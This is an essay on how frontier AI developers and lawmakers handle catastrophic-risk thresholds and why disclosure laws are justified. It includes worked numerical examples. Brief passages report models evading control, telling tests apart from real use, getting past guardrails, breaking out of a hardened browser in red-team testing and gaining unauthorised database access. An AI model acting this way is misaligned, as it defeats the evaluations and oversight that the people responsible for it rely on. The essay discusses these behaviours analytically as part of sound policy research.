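# Transparency requirements for frontier AI safety practices when risk thresholds are uncertain

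## Risk thresholds and why none is agreed

Developers and lawmakers have begun to address catastrophic risk from frontier AI without agreeing on how much risk is too much or how to measure it. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Their models can write software, explain chemistry papers and work through long computer tasks without help. Some of the abilities that make these models useful to a drug company or a security team could also help someone trying to kill many people. Since late 2023, more than a dozen developers have published safety frameworks, which set out how they assess such dangers and decide on safeguards. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require the largest developers to disclose how they manage the risk.

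The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all six of those companies belong, surveyed its members' frameworks and reported an emerging consensus on three areas of danger. The first is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a model could give specialised knowledge to people with few resources. The second is cyberattack, where a model could find software flaws and write code to exploit them, making it easier for less skilled attackers to target critical infrastructure. The third, which the Forum calls "advanced autonomous behavior", covers loss of control, in which a model pursues aims its developer never intended, and the automation of AI research. Automated research harms nobody directly, but if models take over the work of building better models, the other dangers could arrive sooner and leave developers and governments less time to prepare. According to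 the Forum, every member's framework covers at least two of the three areas.

Governments define "catastrophic" differently. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the first American state law of this kind, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded the control of its developer or user, or committed a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight. The list does not include automated AI research. The British government's National Risk Register, which the Forum cites for comparison, reserves "catastrophic" for events with more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions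 of pounds in damage.

### Three kinds of threshold

The word "threshold" has three uses in this field, and they are easy to confuse.

A *risk threshold* is a stated level of expected harm, combining probability and severity, above which a risk is unacceptable. Other industries have had them for decades, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. When a risk falls between two such limits, the operator must usually make it as low as is reasonably practicable.

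A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards. Meta, for instance, lists "PhD level proficiency in biology" as an ability that could enable a biological attack. OpenAI's highest grade for cyber ability is Critical. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if, without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only the goal. The definition does not include a probability or a number of victims.

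A *coverage threshold* determines which companies a disclosure law applies to. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and puts its heaviest duties on developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives the same 10^26 figure for New York, and the National Law Review gives both the computing and the revenue figures for Illinois. The EU's computing threshold is ten times lower. According to Koessler and colleagues, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which brings stricter duties for its provider. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but would not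 be covered by the American laws.

Coverage thresholds are deliberately crude. Koessler and colleagues call training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk and recommend it only as an initial filter. It suits that role because a company can measure it easily and forecast it before training starts. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies, or companies behind the frontier, may one day build models that pose significant catastrophic risk, and that it may then need to legislate again.

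Developers have mostly settled on capability thresholds. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They could define these thresholds by model capabilities, safeguards, deployment contexts or estimates of risk. Capabilities were the practical choice because a developer can give a model a set of hacking problems and count how many it solves. The number of people who will die as a result is harder to estimate because it depends on who the attackers are, what they already know and how well their targets defend themselves.

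Capability thresholds are convenient, but according to Koessler and colleagues they should be derived from risk thresholds. Someone first decides how much risk is tolerable, then draws up a risk model that traces the steps from a model's abilities to harm, and then works out at which level of ability, and with which safeguards, the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. Developers have largely started from the last step, and without the earlier ones nobody can check whether a capability threshold is in the right place. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism two years later in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They argue that capability thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often neglect the surrounding circumstances, which makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate. They list acceptance criteria with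 a meaningful tie to harm as an open problem.

After a model crosses a capability threshold, developers ask whether safeguards have reduced the risk enough to release the model or train it further. This test is the closest current practice comes to a risk threshold. The wording the Forum quotes relies on adverbs, where aviation regulators use a number. OpenAI considers whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" potential harms, and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" them.

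### What a risk threshold needs

A complete risk threshold has six parts: a harm, a probability, a period, a baseline (the risk that would exist without AI), a way to measure how much the model adds to that baseline, and a judgement that this much risk, and no more, is tolerable. Developers, regulators and researchers either disagree about each part or have yet to settle it.

A threshold for harm needs either separate limits for deaths, injuries and economic damage or a way to convert between them, and the Forum acknowledges that developers share no standard quantitative definition of severity. The range of harms a limit covers matters as much as the unit. American regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic release and blast). They later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which is about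 the same total. If one AI developer applied 1 in 10,000 to biological attacks alone and another applied it to all misuse of its models, their standards would be very different despite using the same number. A threshold must also define the area in which harm is counted. American nuclear regulators count people within one mile of a plant for individual risk and within 50 miles for the risk to society, but a company that sells access to its model worldwide has no comparable radius.

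Engineers in older industries can often estimate the probability of a failure by counting past ones. The Forum says that frontier AI estimates are mostly qualitative, and that when developers do give numbers, these often come from consulting experts. Attackers make estimation harder because they choose their methods in response to the defences. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have the intelligence on how many malicious groups exist and what they can do, so neither can produce a good estimate alone.

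A risk threshold needs a period over which the risk is measured. Aviation regulators measure risk per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest twelve months, which would match the business cycle, but note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so an attack that a model helped to start this year could fall outside that period. A longer period would cover more of the harm, but the risk would be harder to assess.

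The Forum's members differ most openly on the baseline for judging a new model's risk. A developer can fix the baseline at a particular date, or it can compare each new model with whatever is already available. In the version of its policy that the Forum reviewed, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessment of a model's risk. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model without comparable protections. To do so, it must confirm that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and still keep stronger safeguards than the competitor. Google has written that its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

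Each approach has drawbacks. A company that holds to a 2023 baseline may put itself at a disadvantage to less careful rivals, and the world may have become more dangerous since then for reasons unrelated to AI. A moving baseline allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". For example, if no release may raise the risk by more than 20% over the previous model, eight releases that each raise it by 10% would all pass, but together they would more than double the risk. Koessler and colleagues see another problem with letting a company include the models it expects from competitors in the baseline, since each company could then justify behaving recklessly by saying that the others will.

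Even when developers agree on a baseline, they differ on what counts as a model's addition to it. According to the Forum, Microsoft considers the marginal uplift that a model provides over currently available tools, including models that anyone can download. Meta looks for "net new" outcomes, which nobody could have achieved with existing resources. A model that made an already possible attack three times as likely would provide a large uplift by Microsoft's standard but possibly none by Meta's. The California Legislature made a similar distinction in statute by excluding information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Thresholds can also distinguish between direct and indirect harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold could cover harm that stems directly from a model's development or use, such as a terrorist's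 attack, and leave out indirect effects, such as harm to workers whom AI displaces.

Regulators outside AI have set limits on tolerable risk by looking at the risks people accept in daily life, by copying other industries, or, less often, by weighing costs against benefits. Copying gives limited guidance because existing limits vary widely. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. Cost-benefit analysis is awkward because the benefits of AI can be hard to measure. Maritime regulators borrowed a ratio of benefit to fatalities from aviation and used company revenue to estimate the benefit, but a scientific discovery made with an AI model may never show up in the model developer's revenue.

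The Forum declines to say what trade-off between risk and benefit is acceptable. It says developers can be open about their thresholds and how they reach decisions, but that settling the trade-off requires public discussion and "appropriate governance structures". Koessler and colleagues likewise consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set the limit. This division of labour is reasonable, but companies are releasing models in the meantime, and each release involves a decision, stated or not, that the risk was worth taking.

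### A worked example

Even if a government set a threshold, it would still have to estimate how much a model adds to the risk. Suppose the harm is a biological attack that kills more than 50 people, the limit is a yearly probability of 10 in 100,000, and the yearly probability without AI is 6 in 100,000. Both probabilities are invented for illustration, but there is some real evidence on the model's contribution.

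In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest public randomised trial of whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, help novices with laboratory biology. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that together model the procedure for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and they had to pick their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

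The main result was that AI access made no detectable difference to how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI access multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this sort by about 1.4. The model gives a 95% probability that the multiplier is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and a multiplier below 1 would mean that AI reduced the chance of success.

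Multiplying the invented baseline by each of these gives three answers.

| Multiplier from the trial | Yearly probability of an attack | Against a limit of 10 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (low end) | 4.4 in 100,000 | below |
| 1.4 (central estimate) | 8.4 in 100,000 | below |
| 2.62 (high end) | 15.7 in 100,000 | above |

The limit corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.67, which is well inside the interval. A developer who wanted to release the model could accurately cite the study's central estimate to argue that it passes, and a critic could just as accurately cite the high end to argue that it fails. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies can use this kind of uncertainty in risk estimates to produce the result they want and make it look plausible.

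With this interval, any baseline between about 3.8 and 13.5 in 100,000 gives answers on both sides of the limit, so the problem is not specific to the baseline chosen here. A government would need to know the yearly probability of a rare and secretive crime quite precisely before it could use the trial to decide whether the model is within the limit. The result also depends on which risk the limit covers. If the same 1 in 10,000 applied only to the risk that the model adds, even the high end would pass, because 15.7 minus the baseline of 6 is 9.7 in 100,000. Developers have not settled which definition to use.

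The true uncertainty is larger than the table suggests, because someone who can complete a laboratory task may still fail at an attack. An attacker would also have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps into one continuous project, none of which Hong and colleagues tested. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of five independent stages, the combined multiplier would be about 5.4 and the invented risk would rise to 32 in 100,000. If the main obstacle were at a stage where AI does not help, the risk would stay near 6 in 100,000. The trial gives little support for simple compounding, since the estimated multiplier for the three core tasks together was 1.32, but it cannot rule out compounding across the stages it did not test. It also cannot show whether easier access to knowledge would lead more people to attempt an attack.

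The trial's size is also a limitation. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of roughly 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they estimate they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They caution against using the result as an estimate of worst-case risk, partly because the technology keeps changing. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the trial, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6. The trial is still far better evidence than a benchmark score, but it took 153 people eight weeks in a real laboratory, and the resulting interval includes no effect. This suggests that measurement may not settle the matter soon.

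### "Cannot rule out"

Capability thresholds are meant to spare developers this difficulty, but they do so only partly, because a developer may be unsure whether a model has reached one. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that, after evaluations over the previous few days, it could not rule out that an upcoming model called Astra had reached the Critical cyber level. By 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra may meet the threshold. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models at that level. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

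It took more than three weeks, partly because OpenAI could not rely on an existing test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the test material during training, a problem known as contamination. The company built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and during that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI then concluded that the threshold had been met. The definition refers to "many" critical systems without giving a number, so someone had to decide that the evidence amounted to "many".

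To its credit, OpenAI acted before it was certain. On the day it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, it also said it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. An imprecise threshold can still be a useful warning if the developer acts when a model comes near it.

OpenAI could not decide from the alarm alone whether to release the model. It judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Its evidence included tests in which people or programs try to talk the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, and refusal is only one of several layers of protection. But an outsider cannot tell whether it is enough, because there is no stated level of tolerable harm to compare with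 the remaining 8.5%, and no published estimate of the real-world effects of those failures.

### The laws and their dates

Legislators acted without an agreed numerical threshold because waiting for one carried its own dangers. The EU's AI Act dates from 2024. California's law sets a level of severity (harm to 50 people or $1 billion in damage) but no probability beyond "foreseeable and material", and it requires each large developer to define its own capability thresholds and describe them publicly. The state's governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according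 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed with Senate Bill 315, signed on 6 July 2026. Its ban on false statements begins on 1 January 2027, and most of its other duties, including annual independent audits, begin on 1 January 2028.

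## The case for requiring disclosure before thresholds are agreed

The legislators who wrote these laws faced what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve from month to month, but evidence about their dangers emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

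Supporters of disclosure laws want to shorten the wait by making developers publish evidence they already have. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers hold most of the evidence about how dangerous their models are.
2. A duty to disclose costs little compared with a restriction on what developers may build or sell, and legislators can revise it more easily if they get it wrong.
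3. The disclosed evidence helps a government decide whether to restrict.
4. Therefore, people who disagree about the size of the risk, and so about restriction, can still agree to require disclosure.

The argument does not need an agreed risk threshold. It does need the premises to be true, and some have better support than others.

### The support for the premises

Few people dispute that developers hold most of the evidence. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a developer knows what data it used for training, what safety problems came up and how the model performed in internal tests, and much of this stays inside the company. Outsiders cannot fill the gap by building a similar model, because a state-of-the-art one costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The leading companies also have internal systems that are more capable than anything the public can use. *The California Report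 on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 transparency index in which major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects after release.

However, developers do not hold all the evidence, and disclosure can reveal only what they have made the effort to find out. Koessler and colleagues observed that governments know more about who might misuse a model, and Bommasani and colleagues consider developers on their own "simply inadequate" at fully understanding the technology's risks.

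*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from "process" regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. A manufacturer has to pay for some testing and printing to add the label, while a ban may force it to stop selling the product. According to Bommasani and colleagues, AI companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own use, which makes it considerably cheaper to disclose.

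Disclosure can still give away trade secrets or help an attacker, and an American court may strike down a duty to publish anything more subjective than plain facts, on the ground that it compels speech. Bommasani and colleagues think developers can avoid most of these problems for now, because the industry's norms are so immature that companies could publish much more before giving up any security or competitive advantage.

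How easily a disclosure rule can be revised depends on how legislators design it. California let developers choose the standards and methods in their own safety frameworks, so the legislature does not have to amend the law each time testing methods improve. The state's Department of Technology must also report every year from 2027 on whether the coverage thresholds need updating (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). But early choices can be hard to change. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the internet, whose designers wrote its first protocols for a small community of people who trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student released a self-copying program that compromised between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day, and the weaknesses it exposed remained after a court had convicted him. A poor reporting format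 could also remain in use for too long, although a legislature can replace it more easily than it can undo the effects of a ban.

Giving the government better evidence also matters to people who want less regulation, because a government without good evidence may impose restrictions anyway. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide. According to *Check before launch*, by the think tank Third Way, officials had not carried out a systematic evaluation or determined that Fable was more dangerous than other models. Another company had found a way around the model's guardrails and alerted officials who had played no part in the earlier safety evaluations. Third Way cites the case in support of mandatory vetting, but a company that fears arbitrary restrictions could also use it to argue for disclosure.

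People who disagree about regulation have still agreed on disclosure. In October 2024, a policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher published the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*. They had disagreed about California's previous AI bill, and still did, but had found "wide areas of agreement" in private conversation. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues were unsure whether slowing down AI development would do more good than harm, so they looked for policies that would have low costs or clear benefits even if automated AI research and its risks proved unlikely. Transparency is the first of the seven areas they cover. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, AI researchers from around the world also ask for "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" from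 frontier developers.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also lists transparency among its principles, partly because it helps "ensure that policy decisions are informed by evidence". A developer's support is weaker evidence for the argument than a sceptical researcher's, because a company that expects regulation has an obvious reason to prefer a moderate law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the heaviest approaches to regulating frontier models have failed to gain traction in American states, while more moderate ones have become law.

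### From a veto to "trust but verify"

California adopted this reasoning after rejecting a stricter bill. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to build shutdown capabilities into their models and required cloud computing companies to check their customers' identities. Critics said it created new liability for harms caused by AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to help the state find a better approach. Their working group published the California Report on 17 June 2025.

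Bommasani and colleagues took the evidence dilemma from the first edition of the International AI Safety Report. They treated gaps in the evidence as a reason to adopt policies that generate more evidence, including public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reporting of harmful events. They also stated the third premise almost in full, writing that knowing how developers handle safety helps a government work out whether it needs further policies to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

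The report calls its approach "trust but verify": the government trusts developers to know their own technology best and lets them describe how they make it safe, but ensures that someone independent can check their claims. Both parts of this principle come from the report's case studies of the tobacco and oil industries, where companies had the best evidence but their public statements could not be taken at face value. From the 1950s, tobacco companies had internal research confirming that smoking was harmful, but they funded campaigns to cast doubt on it. Congress first intervened in 1966, with a one-line warning on the packet. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain.

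Bommasani and colleagues say they are not suggesting that AI companies share those motives. The cases are also limited as evidence, because historians chose them after the harm was known. The cases show that an industry can keep decisive evidence to itself for decades, but not that AI developers have such evidence now.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed a disclosure law as an interim step, because the company estimated that agreed safety standards and evaluation methods could take "months to years" to develop. It argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive in the meantime because evaluation methods go out of date within months. Under the proposal, the largest developers would publish a safety framework and, for each model, a system card. They would also certify that they follow the framework and face legal penalties for lying about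 their compliance. Anthropic acknowledged that "views differ on whether and when AI models could pose catastrophic risks", and said disclosure could give policymakers the evidence they need to decide whether further regulation is warranted.

The news site Axios described this as a "light-touch" approach. It was especially light for Anthropic, which noted that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had similar frameworks. The law would therefore mainly have burdened rivals that published less, but it would also have stopped all of these companies, including Anthropic, from withdrawing their disclosures later. In comments on a draft of the California Report, the digital rights group CDT (2025) had written that voluntary commitments were "not a stable foundation" and that outsiders struggled to compare companies' assessments of the same danger because their methods differed.

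Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 that September. The law itself credits the California Report's principles, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer, who was one of the report's two lead writers. In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting the law into practice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) restates the evidence dilemma and presents the law as a way to ease it. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, government bodies verify the companies' claims, and the results inform later policy.

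By then the case for acting had become more urgent. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that once-hypothetical risks were now documented: models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They call the law a "critical first step" and say more should follow. Many of them are involved in the issue themselves. Cuéllar, a co-author who also co-led the California Report, has since joined Anthropic, and another co-author now works for the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports the law requires.

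### What a report is worth

Economists can test this kind of argument by calculating the value of information, which is how much a decision improves, on average, when the person making it learns something first. The numbers below are invented, and the losses could be in any unit.

Suppose a government loses 10 units, mostly in lost benefits, if it restricts a new model, whether or not the model is dangerous. If it waits, it loses 200 units if the model is dangerous and nothing if the model is safe. It can first require a report from the developer, at a loss of 1 unit. The report flags 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

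Two officials disagree about how likely the model is to be dangerous. The worried one thinks the chance is 10%, and the sceptical one thinks it is 2%.

| Policy | Expected loss, worried official (10%) | Expected loss, sceptical official (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 20 | 4 |
| Require a report and restrict if it flags the model | 6.7 | 2.94 |

The worried official's figure of 6.7 per model comes from her estimate that 100 of every 1,000 such models are dangerous. The reports flag 80 of those and 90 of the 900 safe ones, so the government restricts 170 models at a cost of 1,700. The 20 dangerous models it misses cost 4,000 and the reports cost 1,000, which brings the total to 6,700. The sceptic expects only 20 dangerous models in 1,000. The government would then restrict 114 models at a cost of 1,140, miss four dangerous ones at a cost of 800, and spend 1,000 on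 reports, for a total of 2,940, or 2.94 per model.

With these costs, restriction is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 5%. Without a report, the officials disagree about whether to restrict, because the worried official puts the chance at 10% and the sceptic puts it at 2%. With a report, they agree on what to do whatever it contains, even though they still disagree about how dangerous the model is. If the report flags the model, the sceptic's estimate rises to about 14%, and he now favours restriction. If it does not, the worried official's estimate falls to about 2.4%, and she is content to wait.

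People with quite different views of the risk can also agree on asking for the report. With these numbers, anyone who puts the chance of danger between about 1.3% and 17% should prefer it to either alternative. A rough estimate of the risk is enough here, whereas the biological-attack example in the previous section needed a fairly precise one to decide whether a model was within the limit. This partly answers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers whom Casper and colleagues quote as saying that it is "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of catastrophe from highly advanced AI. An official who refuses to give a number still has to choose whether to restrict, wait or ask for a report.

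But not everyone's estimate falls within the range. Someone who thinks the chance of danger is 30% should restrict at once, because restricting means a loss of 10 and relying on the report means an expected loss of 16.1. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% should wait. People who disagree about the risk can therefore agree on disclosure only if their estimates fall within the range, and its width depends on how good the report is.

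### When a report is worth nothing

Suppose the report flags only 20% of dangerous models and still wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If it does not flag a model, the worried official's estimate falls only from 10% to 9%, so she restricts anyway and loses 11, compared with 10 without the report. If it does flag the model, the sceptic's estimate rises only to 3.9%, so he waits anyway and loses 5, compared with 4. The report changes neither decision and adds 1 to each person's loss. It would have to flag at least 63% of dangerous models to reduce the worried official's total loss, and at least 52% to reduce the sceptic's.

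A weak report does more damage if its readers think it is a good one, and that damage can be far greater than the burden of wasted paperwork. If the worried official trusted the 20% report and restricted only the models it flagged, her expected loss would be 18.1, nearly twice what it would be with no report.

Nobody knows the real detection rate, and there are reasons to doubt that it is high. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, that tests before release often fail to predict how a model will behave afterwards, and that teams hired to find bugs frequently miss them. They consider the new transparency and incident reporting rules too recent to judge how useful they are. Uncertainty about the detection rate is the largest gap in the case for disclosure, and better tests would do more to fill it than longer reports.

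A perfect report is also worthless if nobody can act on it, because the government's losses stay the same and the cost of the report is added to them. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes research on this "regulatory alignment problem", which finds that disclosure rules may be feasible and cheap to adopt but give consumers no protection they can use. Bommasani and colleagues discuss a similar worry, "transparency washing", which means pursuing transparency without making real changes.

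California's disclosure law does not let the state order a developer to shut down a dangerous model. In November 2026, Newsom released recommendations that would give the state this power in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Some take the recommendations as a sign that transparency no longer suffices, but Wiblin points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that they are not yet law. Meanwhile, a report can still influence customers, courts and legislators. A legislature has to pass a law before it can act, however, so it is slower than the official in the example, who can restrict the model as soon as she has read the report.

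The example assumes that harm never occurs before the report, so delay could change the result. If a quarter of the dangerous models do their damage before anyone can act on the flag, the worried official's expected loss with a report rises from 6.7 to 10.7, and she again prefers immediate restriction. The sceptic's rises to 3.74, so he still prefers the report.

The example also assumes that restriction works. If it prevented only half the harm, the worried official would still want the report, but the sceptic would rather wait (4, against 4.54 with the report). A restriction could easily fall short if someone had already stolen the model or a developer in another country released a similar one.

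Both officials assign a loss of 10 to restriction and 200 to disaster. A developer would weigh the choice differently, because it would bear much of the loss from a restriction on its own product and perhaps only a small part of the loss from a disaster. It may therefore prefer not to produce a report that both officials want, which is one reason to make disclosure a legal duty.

### Evidence as a reason for delay

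Casper and colleagues warn that calls for evidence can do harm. Policymakers who refuse to act without strong evidence will neglect dangers that are hard to measure or have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times without disaster before its last launch, and engineers who looked only at that record would have thought it safe. The available evidence also comes largely from companies that regulation would affect. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research for decades because it gave them a respectable reason for inaction.

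Casper and colleagues see the same risk in AI policy. Newsom and a group of California members of Congress opposed Senate Bill 1047 partly because it addressed harms that nobody had yet observed. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that governments should not depart from existing rules until they understand the marginal risks of AI. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), a statement by seventeen researchers, holds that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence about the risks. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the seventeen had industry affiliations that the statement did not disclose.

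Some supporters of evidence-based policy accept part of this criticism. In Stanford HAI's interview *Top scholars call for evidence based approach to AI policy*, one acknowledges that people have used the desire for evidence to "stymie governance". The proposed remedy is for policymakers to encourage the production of credible evidence, for example by making frontier developers more open about how they reduce risks.

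If the government cannot act until someone proves there is a danger, missing evidence protects the developer, which is also the party best placed to supply it. A disclosure rule requires the developer to produce evidence now and makes failure to do so a breach of the law. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but for process regulation, which includes disclosure rules, they think "the exact opposite applies". They list fifteen policies that would produce evidence, including model registration, outside risk assessments and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine fully in place and the United States had one.

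The two camps are closer than their arguments suggest, since the seventeen researchers also write in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that transparency requirements would make it easier to analyse the risks. The camps still disagree about how much has to be settled first. The seventeen researchers want more rigorous study of which companies to cover, because there is "no solid evidence" behind the computing thresholds in current policies. Casper and colleagues answer that such precision matters less for disclosure than for restriction, since covering the wrong company mainly creates some unnecessary paperwork.

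California's experience gives each side some support. The demand for evidence delayed legislation, because the state went without a frontier AI law for a year after the veto, and the law it eventually passed was weaker. But the same demand also led to the California Report, which in turn led the state to require developers to produce evidence it did not have before.

Legislators could still use disclosure as an excuse to put off restrictions, since they can always ask for another year of reports. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a concrete plan for how officials will analyse disclosures and use them in later decisions. Such a plan could set a date for deciding on restrictions and specify in advance which findings would justify them. It could also specify what happens if the reports are too vague to support a decision, so that developers gain nothing from being vague.

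## Why developers share too little without a requirement

A plan for using developers' reports depends on developers writing them, and a law is necessary only if they would not do so anyway. Without one, developers are likely to share too little for four reasons. Customers do not pay them to inform governments or the public. A developer that finds a safety problem pays for the work, while its rivals share the benefit. A developer that reports problems can look worse than one that stays silent. And companies write their documents in such different ways that nobody can combine them. A duty to publish helps with some of these problems more than others, and developers also need a private channel to exchange lessons.

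### What governments and the public do not know

Developers hold most of the evidence about their models, so governments may not see what needs regulating. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. Aviation regulators, by contrast, can carry out broad inspections of new aircraft technology.

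In many markets, buyers can refuse to buy a product until the seller shares the information they want. But someone who pays for a model to write software mainly wants to know how well it writes software, which puts little pressure on the developer to share safety information. If the model also helps an attacker, most of the victims will not be the developer's customers, and the customers have little reason to pay extra to protect them.

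Companies' disclosures fit this pattern. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. Twelve published tests of their main model's capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested the model's risks before release and published the results with it. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help sell a model, while risk results could expose the company to lawsuits. Their risk category includes unintended harms such as bias, so the count does not show how many companies test for catastrophic risk.

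A duty to publish addresses this problem because it applies whether or not a developer's customers ask for the information. Some information, such as the details of a training run in progress, is too sensitive to publish. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report it only to government.

### Lessons that stay inside one company

Developers also know little about each other's failures. Suppose five companies' safeguards share a flaw, finding it costs 10 units, and fixing it is worth 4 units to each company. Finding the flaw would be worth 20 to the industry but only 4 to the company that paid for the work, so no company looks for it. If the fix were worth 12 to each company, one of them would look, but it might keep its finding secret so that its rivals had to spend 10 as well.

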